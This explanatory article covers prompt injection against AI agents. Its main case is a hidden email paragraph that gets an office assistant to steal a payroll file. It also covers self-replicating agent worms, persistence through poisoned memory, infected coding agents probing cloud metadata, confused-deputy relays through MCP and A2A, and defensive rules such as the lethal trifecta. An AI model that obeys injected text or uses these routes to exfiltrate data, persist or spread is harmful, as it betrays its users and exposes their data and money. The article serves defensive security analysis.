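# What an attacker gains by compromising one AI agent, and whether the attack carries over to other models and agents

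## How outside text can take control of an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as answer questions. People use agents to sort email, browse the web and write software. For these tasks, an agent has to read text written by strangers, who can put instructions in it. If the agent follows those instructions, it acts for the stranger with the permissions its user gave it. Text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions is called a prompt injection.

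What an attacker gains this way depends on what the agent can access, how much work the text took to build, whether the same text works on other models, and whether one agent passes it on to the next.

### What an agent consists of

The language model in an AI agent only takes in and produces text. The software around it, called the harness, carries out actions such as opening a file or sending an email. The harness also supplies the model's standing instructions, tools and memory, and holds the permissions that determine which actions go ahead without human approval.

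The harness gives the model its instructions and the user's request. The model writes either a final answer or a tool call, which is a short piece of text in a fixed format that names a tool and its inputs. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text so far (the context) and sends all of it back to the model. A long task may repeat this loop hundreds of times.

The model retains nothing between sessions, so the harness stores notes and loads them later. Many harnesses also load a persistent instruction file into the agent's instructions at each start, and the agent may be able to edit that file. The design of memory, tool permissions and delegation between agents can either limit a security weakness or amplify it, according to the *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers.

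### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

An agent becomes vulnerable when its harness combines the developer's prompt and outside data in the model's context. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes this as F(p || d), where F is the model, p is the developer's prompt, d is the outside data, and || means joining two strings end to end. In an agent that fixes software bugs, for example, p tells the model to inspect a bug report and fix the problem, and d is the report. Whoever files the report chooses d and can write instructions in it.

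Older software had a similar weakness. Many websites build database commands in a language called SQL, and for years attackers typed SQL into web forms and got the database to run it. Programmers fixed this with parameterized queries, which set the structure of the command before the user's input is added, so the database can only treat that input as a value. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this fix does not carry over to AI agents because English, unlike SQL, has no grammar that a parser can use to separate code from data, and because developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

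David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that inside a language model there is "only ever 'next token'", and no instructions or data. A token is the small chunk of text that a model predicts at each step. The post's example is a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate adds a hidden line telling the tool to approve the application, and the line reaches the model in the same form as the recruiter's own criteria.

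Developers label the parts of the context, with markers around the user's turn or a warning that the following text is untrusted, and train models to follow the labels. This helps, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that such labels are not a hard security boundary. A label is itself text, and its effect depends on what the model learned in training. Better labels would also not solve the problem that users often want an agent to act on instructions in outside text, as when they ask it to "follow the setup steps on this page." Whether a sentence in a web page counts as a command then depends on what the user meant, which the model has to infer.

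Models turn every token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and instructions and data share the same space of embeddings. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in such models unless something enforces the separation between control and data. This rules out a guarantee from the model alone. The proof doesn't establish how rare failures can become, which matters more to someone deciding whether to let an agent read their mail.

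Prompt injection can be direct or indirect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for a model released in September 2026, defines an attack as direct when the user tries to override system or developer instructions. An attack is indirect when third-party content, such as an email or a web page, contains malicious instructions meant to redirect the agent beyond the user's request. Indirect attacks are more serious for agents because the victim is the user and the attacker doesn't need access to the user's account.

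### One attack, step by step

Suppose an office manager at a small firm has an AI assistant with tools to read the inbox, search the firm's shared files, and send email. The manager asks it to summarize the day's unread mail.

The model writes a call to the inbox tool, and the harness runs it and adds five emails to the context. Four are ordinary, and the fifth looks like a supplier's question about an invoice. But the fifth also has a paragraph meant for AI assistants below the signature, in white type on a white background. The attacker wrote it to look like part of the firm's bookkeeping routine, and it contains a request to send the latest payroll file to an outside address. The manager would see blank space there, but the model receives the paragraph as plain text, like the rest of the email.

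On the next pass, the model may treat the paragraph as part of the email's content and perhaps mention it in the summary. Or it may treat the paragraph as part of the job and call the file search. The harness confirms that the call has the right format and that the manager has allowed the tool, then runs it. This puts the payroll file in the context, and one more call sends it out from the manager's own account. The model then returns to the original request and writes a tidy summary of four emails.

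Nobody stole a password, and the firm's mail server processed the attachment as one sent by a legitimate user. The hidden paragraph is the payload, meaning the adversarial text or file that an attacker builds to make an agent do a particular thing. Compromise is the state the agent entered when it began acting on the attacker's instructions instead of the manager's.

According to *The Framing Gap* (2026), a study of this kind of leak, the leak requires three things: a secret in the agent's context, a way to read untrusted content, and a tool that acts on the outside world. It fails if any one is missing. Removing the third is harder than it looks, because an assistant without the email tool might still be able to fetch web pages. A page request can carry a secret out inside the address, as Greshake, Endres and colleagues pointed out in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), which introduced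 the indirect attack.

### The 2023 origin

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. Most early work assumed the attacker was the user. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues showed that an attacker could instead plant instructions where someone else's model would retrieve them. They built a test assistant on OpenAI's models, with tools for search, web pages, email, an address book and a simple memory. All the tools returned prepared content, so nothing reached a real system.

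They also tested the attack on a real product, Microsoft's search chatbot Bing Chat, which could read whatever page the user had open in the browser. They put instructions in comments in the page's code, where a reader would not see them, and the chatbot followed them. Requests that its filters blocked when a user typed them got through when they were hidden in the page. In most cases, the injected instructions also stayed in effect for the rest of the conversation.

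In one test, the attackers injected instructions telling the chatbot to find out the user's real name and to be persuasive without raising suspicion. They did not need to specify a technique. A researcher playing the user asked about the weather, and the chatbot then asked about plans for the next day and about work. The researcher claimed to be a journalist and eventually shared a name. The chatbot then offered a link to an exclusive online community, with the name scrambled into the address. These demonstrations used models that are now several generations old, so they provide little evidence of how often such an attack would work today.

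### Delivery, goal, persistence and copying

An attack on an agent has several parts, and they can succeed or fail separately.

Delivery means getting the payload into the agent's context. An attacker can email it to the victim or post it on a page that the agent is likely to retrieve. Greshake and colleagues also describe tricking users into pasting it, and a two-stage version in which a short first injection makes the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere. Delivery is often the easy part of the attack because agents are built to read outside text, but it achieves nothing if the model doesn't follow the injected instructions.

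The goal is what the attacker wants done, such as stealing a file, steering the user to a fraudulent site, falsifying a summary, or making the assistant useless. Some goals are much harder for a payload to achieve than others. A false summary takes one bad answer, whereas the payroll theft took two tool calls in the right order, and either could have failed.

An attack persists if it survives beyond the session. In the office example, the attacker loses control when the manager closes the assistant, unless the payload has left something behind. Greshake and colleagues tested persistence with a harmless injection that made their assistant talk like a pirate and store part of the attack in its memory. After a reset, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory, which brought the injection back into effect. A payload in a persistent instruction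 file would not depend on such a request, because the harness loads the file at every start. Memory is still a target. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, lists a poisoned memory among four attacks on agents that research teams published within ten days in July 2026.

Copying means that the payload spreads to other agents. The 2023 test assistant could read its user's address book and forward the malicious email to everyone in it, which makes the payload a self-replicating injection. Copying is separate from persistence, because a payload can stay in one agent's memory for months without reaching a second agent.

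### Success rates and transfer

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the payload achieves the attacker's stated goal. A payload transfers when it succeeds on a model or agent it was not built for.

Success rates from different studies are often not comparable, because the attempts differ. Changing the wording alone can move the rate from 0% to 100%. In *The Framing Gap*, a standard set of ten classes of injection succeeded 19.5% of the time against a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and never against OpenAI's larger GPT-4o. The experimenters then asked for the same leak in different words, for instance by presenting it as a technical field that the task required. The strongest of these wordings succeeded against GPT-4o every time, so the earlier 0% reflected the first set of wordings more than the model.

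Attack success rates also depend on whether they count scenarios or single attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker, a model trained to find prompt injections so that OpenAI could train other models to resist them. In one test, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, against 13% for human testers. Elsewhere on the same page, OpenAI gives the average success rate over all single attempts, which will normally be lower, since an attacker who fails nine times and succeeds on the tenth has still broken the scenario.

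A low success rate per attempt protects much less well against an attacker who can send email in bulk. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At p = 0.21%, about 330 attempts give the attacker an even chance of succeeding at least once. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts are seldom independent. A model that resists one payload will probably resist a close copy.

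### Still an unsolved problem

In the GPT-6 Astra system card, resistance to indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which implies a failure rate of 0.21% per query. The earlier figure matches the 3.77% failure rate of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Sol failed on only about 0.05% of direct attacks, so it was far more vulnerable to attacks through outside text.

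This is a large improvement in a few months, and GPT-Red is a much stronger attacker than most agents will ever face. But OpenAI trained Astra against the same line of attackers that it used in the test, and an attacker using different methods might do better. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark built on long office tasks by the security company PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so its numbers warrant some care.

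On December 22, 2025, OpenAI published *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, about the agent in its web browser. OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that it expected to work on the problem for years. In one attack that OpenAI's automated attacker found, a malicious email sat in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI had by then trained a new version of the agent against this type of attack. It also advised users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it did not need, check each confirmation request, and give narrow instructions rather than "take whatever action is needed".

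Outside experts doubted that finding and patching attacks would be enough. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, that such testing catches obvious failures without changing the underlying dynamic. David C had reached a similar view two weeks before OpenAI's post, and recommended treating the model as a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that an outsider can trick into misusing them. He also endorses a rule that cuts the agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Under this rule, the office assistant would lose its file search and email tool as soon as it opened a stranger's message. This would have stopped the theft, but it would also have prevented the assistant from sending a file to a genuine supplier, which is roughly the kind of work people wanted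 it to do.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker. Some callers will deceive the worker, so the employer caps the refunds that one worker can grant. The paper reports that the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, the manipulation that con artists use on people, and that filters that look for malicious text usually miss them. Outside researchers reported one such email in 2025, and it worked in half of the tests. In June 2026 Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks software security risks, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, 2026). If some attacks will always get through, the damage depends on what the compromised agent is able to do.

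## Three views of where the main danger lies

Researchers who agree that some injections will always get through disagree about where the main danger lies. Some think compromising one agent already gives an attacker most of what there is to gain. Others expect the worst damage from payloads that pass from agent to agent. A more hopeful group thinks payloads take too much effort to develop and fail too easily for either danger to grow large, and that training is making attacks harder.

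Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) argue for parts of all three views in *Mind Viruses*. Their team, from the AI developer Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL, studied mind viruses, which are ideas or goals that lead the agents adopting them to pass them on to others. They got mind viruses to spread in experiments, but concluded in August 2026 that the threat is limited for now.

### One compromised agent is enough

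The argument starts from the most common multi-agent systems today, coding teams, which divide one software project among several agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a team whose agents all shared one workspace, where even ordinary members could run commands and edit any file. An attacker who controls one such agent can already read the project and change the code. Compromising the other agents would add little access and give the user more chances to notice the attack.

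Open networks support the same conclusion for a different reason. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, connected tens of thousands of them at its peak, and any post there can reach any agent. An attacker could write a payload that persuades each reader to repost it, but Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that it might be easier to flood the site with automated posts. The agents would see much the same thing either way, and flooding doesn't require them to repost anything.

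A similar danger arises when many agents read the same source. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a security study of 15 trading systems from academic papers, found that 14 of them read news, so one poisoned item could reach many agents at once. The study cites the 2013 hack of the Associated Press's Twitter account, when a false report of explosions at the White House briefly pushed US share prices down.

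On this view, the danger grows even if agents never talk to each other, because each new tool or account lets an attacker do more with a single hidden paragraph. OpenAI said in December 2025 that its own browser agent becomes a more valuable target the more it helps its user.

The weak point is the shared machine. Papadopoulos and colleagues gave all the ordinary agents on their team the same role and tools. A company that gives each agent a separate machine and only the permissions its job requires would remove much of what an attacker gains by compromising the first agent.

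### Spread between agents is the larger coming danger

Suppose a company does that, with one agent to answer customer email, another to look things up in the database, and a third to write and run code. Only the first reads anything from outside. Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, call agents like the other two "shielded" and observe that it was much less clear how an attacker could reach them than how to compromise a single exposed agent.

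The theft in the office example needed one agent with access to a secret, untrusted content and a tool that acts on the outside world. A self-replicating injection can combine these even when they are divided among three agents. In one example, the agent that reads a poisoned document passes the injection on to the database agent, which adds private records to it. The coding agent then receives the injection and sends the attached records to the attacker.

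Papadopoulos and colleagues expect their own conclusion to weaken as companies use more specialized agents. The agent with the permissions an attacker wants may then sit several hops inside the network, and spreading may be the only way to reach it. A hop is one transfer of adversarial content from an infected agent to a new one. They also expect the conclusion to weaken when an attacker wants to redirect a whole project, not just steal from it, because that may require influencing a large share of the project's agents.

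They also worry that if an administrator resets one infected agent, its neighbors can infect it again, so the company may have to reset most of the agents at once. They allow for one exception, a "vaccine", which is something like a written warning that makes an agent resistant, so it stays clean after a reset.

#### Forecasts of a worm

A worm is malicious software that copies itself from computer to computer, often without anyone clicking anything. The Morris worm spread across the early Internet within hours in 1988, and Slammer later infected most vulnerable machines in about ten minutes, as *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* recounts. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built an equivalent for AI email assistants and named it Morris II.

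In March 2024 they predicted that such worms would appear in real products within a few years, "maybe even in the next two-three years". They reasoned that the necessary infrastructure and attack techniques already existed, that companies were building AI into cars, phones and operating systems, and that attacks only get better with time. They admitted that few networks of connected agents existed yet, and that a person who approves each outgoing message can stop the worm. But they thought it bad practice to rely on users to make up for a system's flaws, and fully autonomous agents have no one approving their messages.

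*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats Morris II as a demonstration that a worm is feasible, not as a case of one spreading through public email, and this reading seems right. Work since Morris II has moved closer to software that people use. *AgentWorm* (2026) targets OpenClaw, a popular harness for autonomous agents, and *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) studies how worms spread across different agent platforms.

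*The first AI agent worm is months away, if that* (Lemmer-Webber, March 2026) makes a bolder forecast. It predicts that the first such worm will start in an open-source project that uses AI to review or write code. The worm would then use the credentials on a developer's machine to get into other projects, and would probably change its technique from one attack to the next, making it harder to detect.

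The security writer Daniel Miessler gives the most detailed scenario in *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm* (August 2026). Miessler imagines an attacker who has spent months or years collecting email addresses, web forms and other places where an AI might read a stranger's text. The attacker waits until most people have connected an AI to their inbox. Miessler expects this in late 2026 or early 2027, and expects open models to match the leading closed models of mid-2026 by then. The attacker prepares several new injections that work on both open and closed models. Each one exports the victim's data and then sends itself to other people from the victim's account. The scenario ends one morning with terabytes of private data in the attacker's hands or on the public Internet.

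Several things have to go right for the attacker here, and Miessler doesn't estimate how likely any of them is. The essay also describes a quieter version in which the attacker picks fewer targets and uses the stolen credentials without publishing anything. An attacker who wants lasting access has good reason to choose this over a worm, because a mass leak would lead everyone to change their passwords, while a quiet theft could go unnoticed for much longer.

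Events so far fit the cautious reading better. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had found self-replicating injections that worked on its models, but only in simulated environments (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). OpenAI had no sign of their use in a real incident. The three years that Cohen and colleagues allowed run until March 2027.

### How self-spreading content compares with spam

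A worm is only worth building if it does something ordinary spam can't. Low cost is not much of an advantage over spam. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) notes that a traditional worm costs the attacker almost nothing per extra victim, but the same is true of spam emails.

A worm's main advantages over spam are reach and resilience. An infected agent can write to whatever its network lets it contact, from an account the recipients know, whereas a spammer can only write to addresses that accept outside mail. The worm also keeps spreading after its author has disappeared, while spam stops when someone blocks the sender.

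Whether an infection keeps spreading depends on the reproduction number, R, the average number of new agents that one infected agent infects. If an infected agent contacts k new agents and infects each with probability p, then R = kp. Spread grows only when R is above 1, so k must be larger than 1/p. At p = 20%, for example, each infected agent has to contact more than five new ones.

Suppose an attacker compromises ten agents by email. If R is 0.5, those ten infect five more, those five infect two or three, and so on, and the total levels off at about 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20. The attacker could have reached the same total by sending twice as many emails. If R is 2, the total after ten hops is over 20,000.

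This arithmetic assumes that infected agents keep meeting uninfected ones. In practice the uninfected agents run out, and Lee and Tiwari saw fast early growth level off for this reason in a small simulated town of agents. The shape of the network also matters. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* points out that the threshold for spread falls toward zero in a scale-free network, where a few members have a huge number of connections, as an assistant that emails the whole company every morning would.

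An attacker targeting one particular agent doesn't need the attack to spread widely, though. If the target is three hops inside a company and each hop works half the time, a single attempt along that path succeeds one time in eight, and the attacker can try again. So a payload that is useless as a worm can still be a good way to reach the agent that pays the company's bills.

An attack can also fall between spam and a worm. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) demonstrated the theft of email data through an assistant based on Google's Gemini, then outlined how an attacker could extend the attack. The hijacked assistant would send the victim's contacts to the attacker's server, and those contacts would receive new emails containing the same injection. If the server writes the emails, the assistant doesn't have to copy the payload.

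### Payloads are costly and brittle, and training is closing the gap

Everything so far assumes that the attacker has a payload that works. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe making one for a specific goal as fairly expensive and involved, with no guarantee that it will succeed or carry over to other models and settings. Harmful mind viruses also have to act as jailbreaks, getting a model to do things its developer trained it to refuse, so any progress against jailbreaks also helps against mind viruses. In the team's tests, even a short warning in the agent's instructions stopped almost all spread.

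Copying makes an attack harder because each new agent has to both carry out the attacker's task and reproduce the payload, and the copy appears in the agent's output, where a defender can look for it. Cohen and colleagues suggested rephrasing everything an agent writes so that no working copy gets out. In a 2025 revision of their paper, they added a filter that detects the worm as it spreads.

OpenAI argues for training models to resist attacks. Human testers are slow and can't produce enough varied attacks to train a model on, so the company uses automated attackers, most recently GPT-Red. It reports that each release since GPT-5.3 has been more robust than the last. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it was also training future models against an attacker whose goals include self-replication, and it expects those models to resist such injections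 better as a result. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, spoke in Fortune (2025) of "rapid response loops to stay ahead of our adversaries". A company in this position only needs to make attacks cost more than they bring in, which doesn't require a perfect model.

Critics reply that attackers adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original tests. Those tests had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, or automated searches not adjusted to the defense. Nasr and colleagues designed their attacks around each defense and kept revising them according to what worked. Their success rate was above 90% against most of the 12. A low attack success rate in a developer's own test may therefore only show that the test was easy.

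This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on such numbers, but it is weaker evidence about the resources an attack requires than it seems. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a large amount of computing power and explicitly said they were not studying how hard each defense is to break. All of their results are consistent with the view that payloads take substantial resources to develop. GPT-Red also addresses part of the criticism, since it adapts during training to the models it attacks.

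A second reason for caution about falling failure rates is that the attacks that still succeed could do more harm. When Lee and Tiwari compared two older OpenAI models, the stronger one ignored far more of the attacks, but it carried out the attacker's instructions more accurately when an attack succeeded.

### The facts that would settle the disagreement

A worm has to begin with a single compromise, so training that prevents the compromise also prevents the worm. One can therefore consistently think that compromising one agent is enough for an attacker today, that spread will matter more in a few years, and that better models will reduce both dangers. The disagreements are about how much a compromised agent can reach, how much an attack costs, whether it transfers to other models and agents, and whether it survives many hops.

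**Reach** is what the first agent can get to without help. It varies between systems and can depend on how much of the message history each agent sees. In Lee and Tiwari's tests of data theft, when all the agents saw the full history and the team had more than three agents, a payload that didn't copy itself did slightly better than one that did. When each agent saw only part of the history, a non-replicating payload rarely got past the second agent.

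The **effort** an attack takes depends on how often the attacker has to build a new payload. A week of building is little work if the payload succeeds on a million inboxes for a year, but a lot if the next model update breaks it. Miessler expects attacks to take less work as unrestricted open models improve, because attackers can use them to search for new injections. OpenAI is counting on its own automated search to stay ahead.

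Transfer between models matters more for a worm than for spam. A spammer can send each inbox several payloads, one for each popular model, while a worm has to carry several payloads or use one that works on whatever model the next agent uses. If an infected agent contacts ten others and infects each with a probability of 20%, it infects two on average (R = 2). If the payload only works on the model that 40% of them use, R drops to 0.8 and the worm dies out.

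The last concern is the **survival** of the attacker's message as it spreads. Every spam email is a fresh copy from the sender, but a worm's text passes through a model at each hop, and models tend to rephrase text. If 90% of copies stay intact at each hop, only about 12% of chains are still intact after 20 hops. Papadopoulos and colleagues saw some mind viruses keep spreading after most of their original message had faded. Such a virus would be of little use to an attacker who wanted a particular file. An instruction to copy the text word for word helps prevent this but also makes the message look more like an attack.

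## What an attacker can reach through one agent

Every request in the payroll theft passed its access check because it came from an assistant that the manager had authorized. An access check can identify who is making a request, but not whether an attacker prompted it. An attacker who compromises an agent therefore starts with all of its permissions, and can sometimes gain access beyond them.

### The confused deputy

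David C's term for such an agent, a confused deputy, comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers in the 1970s. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write files in a protected directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

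Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own license and the customer's, and had no way to specify which one it was using. Checking file names would not have helped much, because the directory held other sensitive files and some people had good reasons to send output there. Tymshare added a way to switch between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. To send output to a file, a customer would have to give the compiler a capability for it, so a customer without access to the billing records could not have the compiler write to them.

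An AI agent likewise holds its user's authority while taking direction from text that other people wrote. The NCSC, the British agency that published David C's post, calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". The compiler's programmers knew which write served which purpose because they had written separate code for each. A model picks its next tool call based on everything in its context, and the call carries no record of which sentence prompted it. The Record's coverage of the post noted that the traditional fixes for confused deputies don't apply to language models. Those fixes can still apply to the harness and to the services the agent calls.

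### Layers of reach

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, distinguishes an agent's reachable surface from its effective blast radius. The reachable surface is the data, actions and destinations open to the agent. The effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible with security controls in place. Both tend to be larger than you would expect from a list of the agent's tools.

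An attacker who compromises an agent can first reach the data the agent can read. This is often far more than any one task needs, since an assistant that answers questions about any file must have access to every file. Reading doesn't change the files, so it is easy to overlook, but nobody can reverse a leak. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarizes customer cases and drafts replies, with a person approving each reply. The approval covers only sending the reply. By then the agent has already read the sensitive records and may be able to disclose them by another permitted route.

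The attacker can also use the agent's tools and choose their inputs, so the worst use of a tool matters more than the usual one. For example, a tool for updating supplier records can also change a supplier's bank details. Spending limits help, but they don't prevent every unauthorized action. In another of OpenAI's examples, an invoice agent notices that a subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. Although the vendor and the amount are both within its limits, nobody authorized the agent to enter into a contract. This example involves no attacker, but an injected instruction could exploit the same gap.

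Stealing stored credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, is more useful to an attacker than making the agent take a single action, because the credentials work without the agent. The attacker can use them from another computer after the user has closed the session. OpenAI warns that a token may remain valid at another service after the task ends, and that revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way.

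McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a guide from the security company Sophos, recommends keeping credentials away from the model. The agent names a tool, and a separate process attaches the key and returns only the result. But if the agent writes the web request itself, a compromised agent can address it to the attacker's server, and the process will attach the key. A stricter version fixes the destination and format of each request in advance, which means someone has to define every new integration before the agent can use it. Even with this restriction, a compromised agent can misuse a service through the permitted tool without seeing the key.

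If the agent can run commands, an attacker can use it to reach the machine it runs on. That may give access to saved browser sessions, source code and internal services that accept connections from that machine. A harness doesn't isolate any of this unless it runs the agent in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can use. McKerchar notes that most harnesses ship with a sandbox but often leave it off by default. On a rented cloud server, the attacker can also try the metadata service, an internal address that can give out the server's own cloud credentials. In one experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues, infected coding agents abandoned their task and began probing the metadata of their Google Cloud sandbox.

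An attacker can use an agent's memory and instruction files to affect its later sessions. McKerchar compares a poisoned memory entry to a backdoor that loads in every session. Later sessions may also have broader permissions than the first. For example, a payload saved to the agent's notes while it reads newsletters on Monday can take effect when it opens the payroll on Friday. McKerchar recommends treating any change to an agent's tools, credentials or network rules as a privileged action that the agent can propose but only a person can approve. These reviews can take hours.

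The last layer consists of other agents and services that trust the agent's requests.

### Requests relayed through MCP and A2A

Agents reach most outside services through shared protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to data and to tools, which are offered by programs called MCP servers. Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent delegate a task to another. Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, finds that the two protocols face similar attacks. A connection through either protocol can create a second confused deputy.

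An MCP server often has its own credentials and runs inside the company network. Pillar Security found two flaws in an MCP server for Grafana, a system-monitoring program. One let a caller who had not logged in run tools under the server's identity. The other let a logged-in caller make the server send requests to places that only the server could reach. In both cases the server used its own authority to carry out the caller's instruction, much as happened at Tymshare. Pillar Security tested the flaws on controlled targets, not on a live Grafana system.

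The second flaw, server-side request forgery, is common. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, October 2026) reports that five organizations with no shared owner had each fixed one. They were Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. In each case, an MCP server took an address from an agent and sent a request to it without checking where it led. Anyone who could steer the agent could therefore make the server send requests to internal systems. One of the JPMorgan server's two content-fetching tools checked addresses against a list of approved domains, but the other fetched any address the caller supplied. Google's flaw received a severity score of 8.0, and *CVE-2026-14540 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database (NVD), attributes it to software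 that failed to control redirects safely.

The independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin reported all five flaws. Mohiuddin had predicted in May that unrelated teams would make this mistake, and the fixes support that prediction. But each fix concerns an agent and a server, and none shows a request passing from one agent to the next.

That larger claim comes from the same researcher's earlier work. Syed (2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes a route with four steps:

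1. An injected instruction enters content that an agent reads.
2. The agent calls an MCP tool against an internal service.
3. The agent delegates a task through A2A to a second agent, which inherits the first agent's trust.
4. The second agent negotiates with an outside service under the first agent's identity.

The draft calls this "Protocol Pivoting". The May 2026 preprint *Protocol Pivoting* adds a route in the other direction, in which an attacker impersonates an agent over A2A to access MCP tools.

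Syed reports no test of the whole route. The draft's scanner for vulnerable servers ran only against test servers built to contain the flaws, and the draft leaves movement between protocols for further analysis. The October fixes are good evidence for the second step because they show that real software had the weakness. The third step is plausible because an agent that accepts delegated work has to trust some other agent, but how often that trust would lead it to carry out a harmful task is unknown.

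MCP won't close the gap soon. According to *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026), the July 28, 2026 revision moved security enforcement from the protocol to companies' own servers and developers. So each developer has to know, for example, that a server should check an address when it connects, because an attacker can change where the address points after an earlier check.

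### Two rules for predicting harm

The three conditions for a leak in *The Framing Gap* are better known as the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Willison (2025), a programmer who also coined the term "prompt injection", warned against combining them in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. He notes that vendors have usually fixed reported cases by blocking the route through which data could leave.

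Those fixes don't protect a user who connects tools from several sources. A tool that reads email and a tool that loads images from the web may each be safe alone. Together, they let a stranger leak private data by sending an email that makes the agent load an image from an address containing that data. MCP makes such combinations easy, and no single vendor can see all of them.

The trifecta predicts theft of data, but it doesn't cover an attacker who wants to delete files or move money. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens it. An agent should have at most two of three properties within a session:

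- [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it changes state or communicates externally

If a task needs all three, the agent should not act without a person's approval or some other reliable check.

Meta applies the rule to an email assistant in three ways. Without A, the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, so the payload never arrives. Without B, it runs in a test environment that holds no sensitive data. Without C, it can write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. An agent may also switch configurations during a session, for example by researching a question on the web and then losing its outside connections before it opens internal files.

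The rule is a good first check, but it has two weaknesses. First, Meta lets an agent restart the count in a new session with a fresh context, but if the agent saves notes, a payload from an earlier session may come back with them. An agent that loads its own memory should therefore count as reading untrustworthy input, unless someone controls what goes into that memory. Second, two properties can still be enough for some harm. An agent with A and B but not C can give its user false information, which Meta acknowledges and classes as a less serious outcome. That is usually fair, although a user who is given a false bank account number could lose a lot of money.

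### An office agent, one permission at a time

Suppose the office manager's assistant has gained new permissions over a year. It can now read the inbox and the firm's shared files, send email to anyone, fetch web pages, pay invoices of up to $2,000, run scripts on the manager's laptop, and edit its own instruction file.

An attacker could now use a hidden paragraph in one email to copy the payroll and the manager's correspondence, pay invoices for work that nobody did, write to clients in the manager's name, and collect any passwords that a script on the laptop can read. The attacker could also add a line to the instruction file that would restart the attack the next morning. Each row of the table removes one permission and leaves the other six in place.

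| Permission removed | What the attacker loses | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Read the inbox | Email as a way in, and the assistant's access to old messages | Everything else, if the payload arrives in a web page or shared file |
| Read shared files | The direct route to the payroll | Attachments in the inbox, and copies of shared files on the laptop |
| Send email | The direct way to write in the manager's name | Data can leave inside a web address or through a script |
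| Fetch web pages | One way in and one way out | Theft by email or script |
| Pay invoices | Direct payments | An email from the manager's account that asks a colleague to pay |
| Run scripts | Passwords and files on the laptop | Theft by email or web request, payments, and persistence |
| Edit the instruction file | The simplest way to persist | A script that edits the file anyway |

Removing any one permission won't prevent data theft, because email, web requests and scripts can each carry data out. The firm should remove scripts first, since they can do the work of several other permissions. Once it has removed all three, the attacker has no easy way to get the payroll out but can still pay a false invoice. If the firm also removes payments and edits to the instruction file, the assistant can only read and report. A payload could still make it tell the manager that a supplier has changed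 banks, and the manager might then send the money personally.

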